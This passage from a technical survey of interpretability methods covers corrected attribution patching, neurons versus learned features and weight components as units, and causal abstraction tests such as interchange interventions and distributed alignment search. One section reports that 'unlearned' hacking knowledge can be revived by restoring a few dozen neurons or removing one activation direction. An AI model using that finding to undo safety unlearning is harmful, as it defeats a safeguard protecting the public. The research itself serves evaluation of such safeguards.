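The correction increased the time per prompt from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds on GPT-2 small and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. These times are for one product that covers all components at once, which mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with the others. The formula for patching one component needs only that component's own curvature, and isolating it takes a separate product for each component.

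### Learning from a few exact measurements

Patching one component exactly also reveals how wrong its estimate was, and other estimates may be wrong in a similar way. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, build a method called Guided-AP on this idea. For the neurons of one layer on one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every effect by attribution patching.
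2. Rank the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron not patched exactly.
4. Patch 192 more neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.

The comparison method spends the same time exactly patching the largest estimates and leaves the rest uncorrected. Guided-AP had 17 to 26% less error than this method on Google's Gemma-2-9B across three tasks, 11 to 24% less on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and 14 to 18% less on Qwen3-32B. When the researchers recomputed the final step of the reference measurements at higher precision, the gains on Gemma fell to between 10 and 23%, so rounding may account for part of the shared error.

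The sample has to be representative. The comparison method has already measured the neurons with the largest estimates, but using their median error made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

The next table gives timings for one 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B on the indirect-object task. The error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
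|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| With exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| With one-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| With five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Attribution patching was already accurate for these neurons, so Guided-AP removes only about half a percentage point of error. The one-step second-order correction took about eight times as long per neuron as an exact patch, and five steps on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The shared product for all components would be faster, but its interaction terms can be large. With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined interactions of a typical head were 77 times as large as its own curvature.

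Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads in two Qwen models, the researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and added each head's mean error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79%. Where the correction helped, it had saved as much computation as the exact measurements required after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

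On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. The researchers attribute this to biased sampling, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large. A user would need some exact measurements on new prompts to know which of these two cases applies.

### When to patch exactly

Exact patching matters most for large components. Zhang and Wang found that gradient estimates had median errors of 42 to 45% for the whole residual stream in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, compared with 4 to 5% for single attention heads. A large component changes more between the two inputs, and the gradient's linear approximation is less accurate over a larger change. A model has few layers, so patching them all is usually practical. Kramár and colleagues give similar advice, and suggest gradients mainly for heads and neurons.

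Any component reported as important should also be patched exactly, which takes one run per prompt. A component reported as unimportant needs the same check, since saturation and cancellation both produce estimates near zero. If there are too many components to check individually, patching random subsets can at least bound the size of the effects that the estimates missed.

Exact measurements still depend on the choice of source input. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this choice by looking for directions that the weight gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, their rankings were about as good as or better than those from EAP and its variants. However, they found these directions without intervening on the model, and they still used source inputs to test the rankings.

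Accurate scores for single components also do not show what a set of them does together. Testing a whole circuit requires replacing the activations of all components outside it at once. This adds only one forward pass per prompt once the source activations are recorded, so the extra compute is not a reason to skip the test.

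## Neurons, learned features or weights as the unit of explanation

Patching can assign effects only to the units the experimenter chooses. In the OR network, h1 and h2 each score 0 on the input (1, 1) when ablated alone. We can also describe them by their sum, s = h1 + h2, and their difference, d = h1 − h2. Since y = s − ReLU(s − 1), setting s to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, while changing d with s fixed has no effect. So s accounts for the whole output, even though neither neuron seems to matter when ablated alone.

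Ideally, a unit has a meaning people can state and an effect they can isolate, but many units have only one of these. For example, a neuron k = ReLU(x1) whose output connects to nothing has a perfect label ("x1 is on") but no effect. A neuron with a large effect may have no short description. Much of the recent debate about neurons is about their labels.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

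A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Ablating it on a varied set of photographs would mix the effects of the two concepts.

The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two units, whose values can be negative, have to represent three features. The directions can sit 120° apart:

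A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the dot product with each feature's direction is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If A and B are both present, each gives only 0.5, so the scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. The first unit responds to all three features, so it has no simple label.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two units without interference, yet each unit responds to both.

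### Learned features

If the features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. One method is to train a second, smaller model called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It takes an activation vector x from the network and computes a longer vector of feature activations f, from which it rebuilds x:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training rewards an accurate x̂ and penalises active features, so only a few features are active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. To intervene on a feature, the experimenter changes its activation and adds the change, multiplied by the feature's column, to x. Transcoders are similar models that approximate the computation of an MLP instead of reconstructing its activations.

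Anthropic (2024) extended sparse autoencoders from a one-layer transformer to a large language model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to an image classifier, where they revealed detectors for curves that no single neuron seemed to detect and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

None of this changes the original network's weights, but training the second model takes extra compute. Its reconstruction x̂ is also imperfect, and the error x − x̂ still affects the output, so an explanation must either include an unlabelled error term or describe a slightly different network. On a benchmark covered later, these features did no better than neurons.

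### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a behaviour really involves more neurons than learned features. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 460,000 MLP neurons. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" instead of "do". The metric m is the logit difference between the two verb forms. They scored each circuit on two ratios:

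- Faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]
- Completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here "nothing" means every unit of the chosen kind is set to its mean value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This faithfulness score compares only outputs, so it is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense.

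Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP, which mixes its neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with neurons.

A better way of ranking neurons, called RelP, closed the remaining gap. RelP treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants during the backward pass. For example, many MLPs use the function x · σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and RelP holds σ(x) at its current value. It takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the paper's version of Integrated Gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both ratios, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The neuron circuits were then about as small as those made of learned features.

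They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. The "state" group had equally clear labels, but rescaling it did not change the top answer. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, the example does not show how many of the other 234 have a clear role.

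Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for neurons that do arithmetic in Llama-3-8B. They used attribution patching to select 2,000 candidates in each late layer, then tested those with exact activation patching. A small set of neurons ranked highly whether the problem appeared in symbols, Python code or words. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

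They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The transfer alone is weak evidence for that, because both runs involve the same numbers and probes could decode the answer from the last token in these layers. The copied activations may therefore have carried over an answer that earlier components had already computed, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

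### The case that networks are "already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence. Cammarata describes the essay's thesis as a working hypothesis.

The original example of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. Researchers assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. In versions with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100%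 of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts to detect further, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think them unrelated.

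In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations an auditor considers and on what counts as one thing. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, also notes the essay's findings that layers with very few neurons stayed interpretable and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

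The InceptionV1 results give good reason to doubt that polysemantic neurons are inevitable. However, they do not fully explain the extra features that the 2024 study of curve detectors found in the network's early layers, because the architectural faults mainly affected the late layers. The audit also measures how easily people can label neurons, which provides little evidence of how much each neuron affects the output.

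A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested effects directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of many small MLPs (experts). Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions by intervention. A model given only a neuron's description predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and these predictions replaced the real activations. For strong activations, this undid 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible replacement could. This result is stronger evidence than the descriptions' 95% accuracy at predicting whether a neuron would fire, because the accuracy test used random text for comparison.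 The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### Replies to the neuron studies

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 models. For each, the authors measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary models, those without experts.

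| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve the difference between two logits, whereas the loss depends on the model's predictions for all kinds of text. A person could perhaps check 200 labelled neurons, but not 286,000 for every token.

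The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The comparison does not yet include the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends less on the token itself.

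testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader issue. One of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A label that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on exactly those inputs.

### Labelling a neuron by what it writes

An MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can be labelled by the inputs that activate it or by what it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) concentrates on what neurons add. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in response to two unrelated kinds of prompt, those asking about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those asking who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when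 the neuron activates does not mention "John".

They read the contributions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses gradients to translate a vector in a middle layer into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages gradients over many token positions, and that some of these gradients are noisy enough to distort the result. A label from the lens therefore describes a typical effect, and measuring the effect on a given prompt still requires an intervention.

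In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network when moved to other layers. In experiments that switched neurons off to study how the model recalls facts, it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented related concepts. Neurons involved in recalling facts can therefore be easy to label even when no single one has much effect.

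In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They selected the neurons without further training, using each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most and its J-lens readings. This worked better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when labelled data is available and the only goal is to detect a category.

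Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, gives the main figures. Some of these models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

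In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. This is strong evidence that those neurons help to hide the knowledge, because the intervention reverses the change. For two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations instead raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. For those two methods, a direction that may involve many neurons was the more useful unit.

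Steering can fail for units with convincing labels. In an experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, researchers collected ten groups of three to five learned features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the output on the prompt being tested. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", for example, three features seemed to represent blue, but only one steered the answer. The researchers chose the groups because they had this property, so the experiment does not show how common it is. *Detection Is Not Enough*, a small project on Gemma 3 4B, also reports that steering often fails on units from which a property can be read well.

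### Splitting the weights

Neurons belong to MLPs, so even a complete set of neuron labels would leave attention unexplained. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights themselves, including those in attention layers. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the incoming activations, v_c, and writes to one direction in the output, u_c. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Training adjusts the vectors u_c and v_c while W stays fixed, and aims for four properties:

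- The parts add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is simple.

The third property is much stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. We can treat each of the OR network's seven connections as a subcomponent. On the input (1, 1), keeping only the connections from x1 to h1 and from h1 to y gives the right output, 1, so these two pass the usual test. But if we also restore the connections from x2 to h2 and from h2 to y, the output becomes 2, because g is still missing. An explanation that satisfies the stricter condition needs six of the seven connections, including all three that involve g. It can omit either x1 to h1 or x2 to h2, so even this test can miss one of the two inputs to an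 OR.

A large network has too many combinations of parts to test them all. An earlier version of the method removed random combinations, but this can miss parts whose effects cancel. Suppose 50 supposedly unimportant parts each add 1 to the output and another 50 each subtract 1. If each part has an even chance of removal, the output typically changes by about 5. Removing only the parts that subtract changes it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use *adversarial* ablation, which searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and train the subcomponents to withstand it.

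They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than transcoders did under standard training, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. In the attention layers, it found subcomponents with specific roles that spanned several heads, so patching one head at a time would split them. They also used their understanding of the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. This edit is useful evidence of an isolated effect, but it calls for the same caution as ROME's edits.

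Weight decomposition has not yet been shown to work on models with billions of weights, and like a sparse autoencoder it requires a separate round of training. Neurons need neither that training nor an error term, so they are the sensible units to try first in an MLP. Learned features or weight components are worth the extra compute if the effect turns out to be spread over too many neurons to follow, or if it depends on attention.

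## Testing whether a simpler algorithm describes the network

A label for a neuron or a weight component describes one part of a network, but not how the parts combine to produce an answer. An algorithm can describe how they combine. To test an algorithm, researchers intervene on it and on the network in matching ways and check whether the results agree. If they do, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

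For the OR network, one candidate algorithm copies x1 into a variable A and x2 into a variable B, then computes Y = A OR B. A naturally corresponds to h1, B to h2 and Y to y. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to g.

### The state map and the intervention map

The theory did not start with neural networks. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models with different levels of detail describe the same system. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, yet temperature and pressure are enough to work out what heating it will do. Two functions connect a detailed model L with a simple model H:

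- The *state map* τ turns a full set of values for L's variables into values for H's variables.
- The *intervention map* ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H.

H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) says that a simple model describes a detailed one only if two procedures give the same result. The first is to intervene on the detailed model and translate the result into the simple model's terms. The second is to translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model.

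Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to show how a simpler description can fail. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their diet experiments contradicted one another. Total cholesterol is the sum of harmful LDL and protective HDL. Two diets can raise it equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. In the OR network, by contrast, h1 and h2 can be replaced by their sum, because y depends on them only through that sum.

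Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is too permissive, because the researcher can choose ω freely. In one of their examples, X1 causes X2 in the first model, but the two are unrelated in the second. The only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs these interventions, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, despite this causal difference.

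They prevent this by deriving ω from τ. An intervention on L matches the intervention on H that leaves the same set of high-level states possible. They also require τ to reach every state of H, so the simple model cannot contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks. In *constructive abstraction*, the version they expect to be most useful, each variable of H stands for a separate group of variables in L, and some variables of L may be left over. The *alignment map* specifies these groups and how to translate their values.

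Under this definition, do(h1 = 1) in the OR network matches do(A = 1), and the two routes agree for every setting of h1 and h2 to 0 or 1. They disagree once we allow interventions on g. On the input (1, 0), do(g = 1) lowers y to 0. The algorithm has no counterpart to g, so the matching intervention changes nothing and Y stays at 1.

A different algorithm does cover g. Let C = x1 + x2, let D be 1 if C is 2 and 0 otherwise, and let Y = C − D. C stands for h1 + h2, and D stands for g. But this algorithm has no intervention that matches do(h1 = 1), because fixing h1 at 1 still allows C to be 1 or 2. Each algorithm correctly describes the network under its own set of interventions.

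### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the theory into a test for trained networks. An *interchange intervention* is activation patching performed on the network and the algorithm together:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm and the part of the network that may represent it.
2. Run both on a source input, and record the activations of that part and the value of that variable.
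3. Run both on a base input with the recorded values in place, and recompute everything downstream.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.
5. Repeat for other pairs of inputs, then for other variables and other parts of the network.

When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), h1 in the OR network becomes 1 while h2 and g stay at 0, so y = 1. In the algorithm, A becomes 1 while B stays at 0, so Y = 1, which matches the network's output.

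*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. For a variable A matched to a part Z of the network,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[τ(N(b | do(Z = Z(s)))) = H(b | do(A = A(s)))]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N and H are the outputs of the network and the algorithm, Z(s) and A(s) are the values recorded on the source input, and 1[...] is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are the same input in every pair, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy at reproducing the algorithm's answers.

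With four inputs there are 16 pairs, and h1 passes on all of them, so its IIA is 1. Now match A instead to the idle neuron k = ReLU(x1), whose output connects to nothing. Three of the 16 pairs show what happens:

| Base | Source | Algorithm's Y | y after swapping h1 | y after swapping k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

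Swapping the idle neuron k never changes the network's output. The algorithm's output shouldn't change on 12 of the 16 pairs, so k scores 0.75 overall, but it scores 0 on the four pairs where the output should change. An IIA means little without a baseline. Geiger and colleagues paid particular attention to swaps that should change the answer.

Their main experiment used pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A fine-tuned BERT language model classified 88.5% of test pairs correctly, compared with 46.3% for an older kind of recurrent network. The candidate algorithm works out how corresponding phrases, such as the two object phrases, relate to each other, then combines these relations step by step to determine how the whole sentences relate. The researchers made a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples and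 searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded. They found a sizeable set in BERT for almost every step of the algorithm, but the sets in the recurrent network were much smaller.

They also trained probes on the same activations. The probes could decode the relation between the object phrases at almost every location tested, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few. BERT therefore uses the information at only a few of the locations that encode it.

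### Exact and approximate abstraction

An exact abstraction allows no failed swaps, a standard most trained networks can't meet. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, which requires choosing a measure of the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the distances. IIA scores each swap as a match or a mismatch and takes the mean. Geiger and colleagues note that *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance rather than the mean.

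Whether to use the mean or the largest distance depends on what the explanation is for. An algorithm with a mean score of 0.99 usually predicts the network, but the mean can hide a rare input on which the two diverge badly. The largest distance exposes that input, but it is of little use with a match-or-mismatch score, because a single mismatch gives the worst possible result.

### Distributed alignment search

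A swap can also fail because the experimenter picked the wrong part of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* demonstrates this with a small network that computes x1 AND x2:

- h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
- h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, which counts as true if it is positive

If h1 stands for x1, copying h1 from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should make the answer true, but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false. The hidden neurons hold x1 and x2 in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. If we undo the tilt, copy only the first coordinate and restore the tilt, the output is 0.08, which is true. The algorithm was correct, and the first test failed because it aligned x1 with h1 alone.

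*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. Let h(b) and h(s) be the activations of a layer on the base and source inputs, R an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with reflections), and M a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. The intervention replaces h(b) with

h* = Rᵀ[(I − M) R h(b) + M R h(s)]

Training then looks for the R that minimises

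Σ CE(N(b | do(h = h*)), H(b | do(A = A(s))))

over many pairs of inputs. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. It replaces the match-or-mismatch score because gradient descent needs a smooth objective. Only R changes. (Training the network's weights on the same kind of objective, with the alignment fixed, would instead push the network towards the algorithm.)

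The main experiment used a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is true if "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false, so (A, A, B, B) is true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm computes the two equalities and compares the results. In the first layer of a network that solved the task perfectly, DAS found an alignment for both variables with an IIA of 0.97 when each variable had two of the 16 dimensions, and 1.00 when each had eight. A brute-force search for alignments with whole neurons found none that scored above 0.60. An alternative algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored about 0.5 even with DAS.

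These scores come from the training pairs, so they measure how well a rotation can fit those pairs, not how well it generalises. The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as reassurance that DAS does not introduce behaviour the network lacks, but the result for large layers is also a reason for caution with language models, whose layers have thousands of dimensions.

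A wrong description can also get a perfect score. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split this representation almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into the identities of the two words. The representation was storing the words, and the alignment could still score perfectly because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. On the equality task, a similar split failed, which is better evidence that the network had computed the relation itself.

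### Four algorithms for a price check

DAS requires the experimenter to fix the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number during training. It starts with a soft mask that partly copies each rotated coordinate, and sharpens the mask until it copies each coordinate fully or not at all.

They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. Each prompt gave two price limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then an amount. Alpaca had to answer yes if the amount lay between the limits and no if it did not. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. The researchers tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

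| Variables the algorithm computes on the way | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.85 or more | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.85 or more | 0.50 |
| The mid-point of the two limits | about 0.72 | 0.60 |
| The two limits together, as one interval | about 0.72 | 0.60 |

IIA can rarely exceed the model's own accuracy by much, so the first two algorithms did about as well as any could. The two are compatible because the first is the second with one variable left out. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against each limit, and report that the alignment still held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

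The evidence for the two limit checks is good, but the evidence against the other algorithms is weaker. Apart from one control position, the search covered only the text from the first digit of the amount onwards, in seven of the 32 layers. Alpaca could have worked out the mid-point earlier, while reading the limits. Wu and colleagues say that, with such methods in general, an alignment may exist even if the search doesn't find it.

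### The inputs on which an explanation holds

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on most inputs and useless on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases, extending the search for successful sets of examples in the 2021 study. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
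2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph that links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

The last step is important because a researcher who selects inputs after seeing the results can always find some that fit.

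In a test case, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where each o is a simple comparison between tokens. At one location, DAS gave an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. The graph divided the inputs into two groups. In one group, "o1 AND o2" was always false, so the answer equaled o3. The location evidently tracked o3 rather than the final answer. This suggested adding "o1 AND o2" to the algorithm as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on the new variable separated o1 from o2 and recovered the whole formula. It also ruled out (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), a different computation that always gives the same answer.

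The method also worked on a case that earlier researchers had analysed by hand. Google's Gemma-2-2B is given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, and the successful group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. For inputs that a classifier based on learned features assigned to this group, IIA was 98%. So the explanation is accurate for statements near the start or at the end of the list, and the model must handle the middle ones differently.

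A third result is harder to interpret. A variant of DAS, used on Llama-3.1-8B to find a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city, reached an IIA of only 14.3%. The graph contained dense groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer "English" unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would also pass. It would produce much the same groups, just as the idle neuron k passes on most pairs. To guard against such false passes, the 2021 study required each set to contain at least one swap that should change the answer.

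Li and colleagues tested the procedure mostly on algorithms with a single variable. It improves an algorithm that somebody has already proposed, whereas other researchers derive the simpler model from the network itself.

### Testing a variable without writing an algorithm

The formula for IIA uses only the algorithm's final output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) therefore requires the researcher to supply only a list of the answers that a variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change the answer, rather than an algorithm.

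Their example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list is the four labels in order. The network supplies its own reading of the variable, which is the probability of each label divided by the total for all four:

q_i = p(o_i) / Σ_j p(o_j)

After a swap, the network's answer to the base question should reflect its reading of the source question. If the network identifies the fourth option as correct on the source question, it should answer A on the coconut question. Training adjusts a low-dimensional subspace until swaps have this effect. Every training target comes from the unaltered network, so no one has to supply the right answers.

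On a standard benchmark, the method did about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training time. It did worse on a set of factual questions where the model's probabilities were spread over many answers. Its clearest advantage was on school science questions, for which no short algorithm exists. In 111 swaps, Gemma-2-2B had answered the source question wrongly. With the method, the altered model gave the same wrong answer in 85.9% of these swaps, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers, which don't match the model's behavior on questions it gets wrong.

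In a further test, the source question had digits as labels and the base question had letters. The swap moved the answer to the source's position in 92 to 96% of cases. With letters in the source and digits in the base, this fell to 45 to 49%, although the model answers questions with digit labels well. The model apparently doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits, and may use a second mechanism.

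With this shortcut, a successful swap shows that a subspace carries the position of the chosen option, but not how the model works out which option to choose. The shortcut also saves little work for some variables. For example, the researcher has to do an addition to list the possible answers for its carry.

### Whether abstraction amounts to explanation

Whether Alpaca "checks the lower limit" depends on what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written as a causal model. This suggests that a network carries out an algorithm if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is a causal abstraction of the network.

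This account can distinguish networks with the same outputs, which is one argument for it. In the other network for OR, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the hidden neuron is 0 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But A is 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 1), so no translation of that neuron's value can recover A. Under this account, the original OR network therefore computes A and B separately in its hidden layer, while this one does not.

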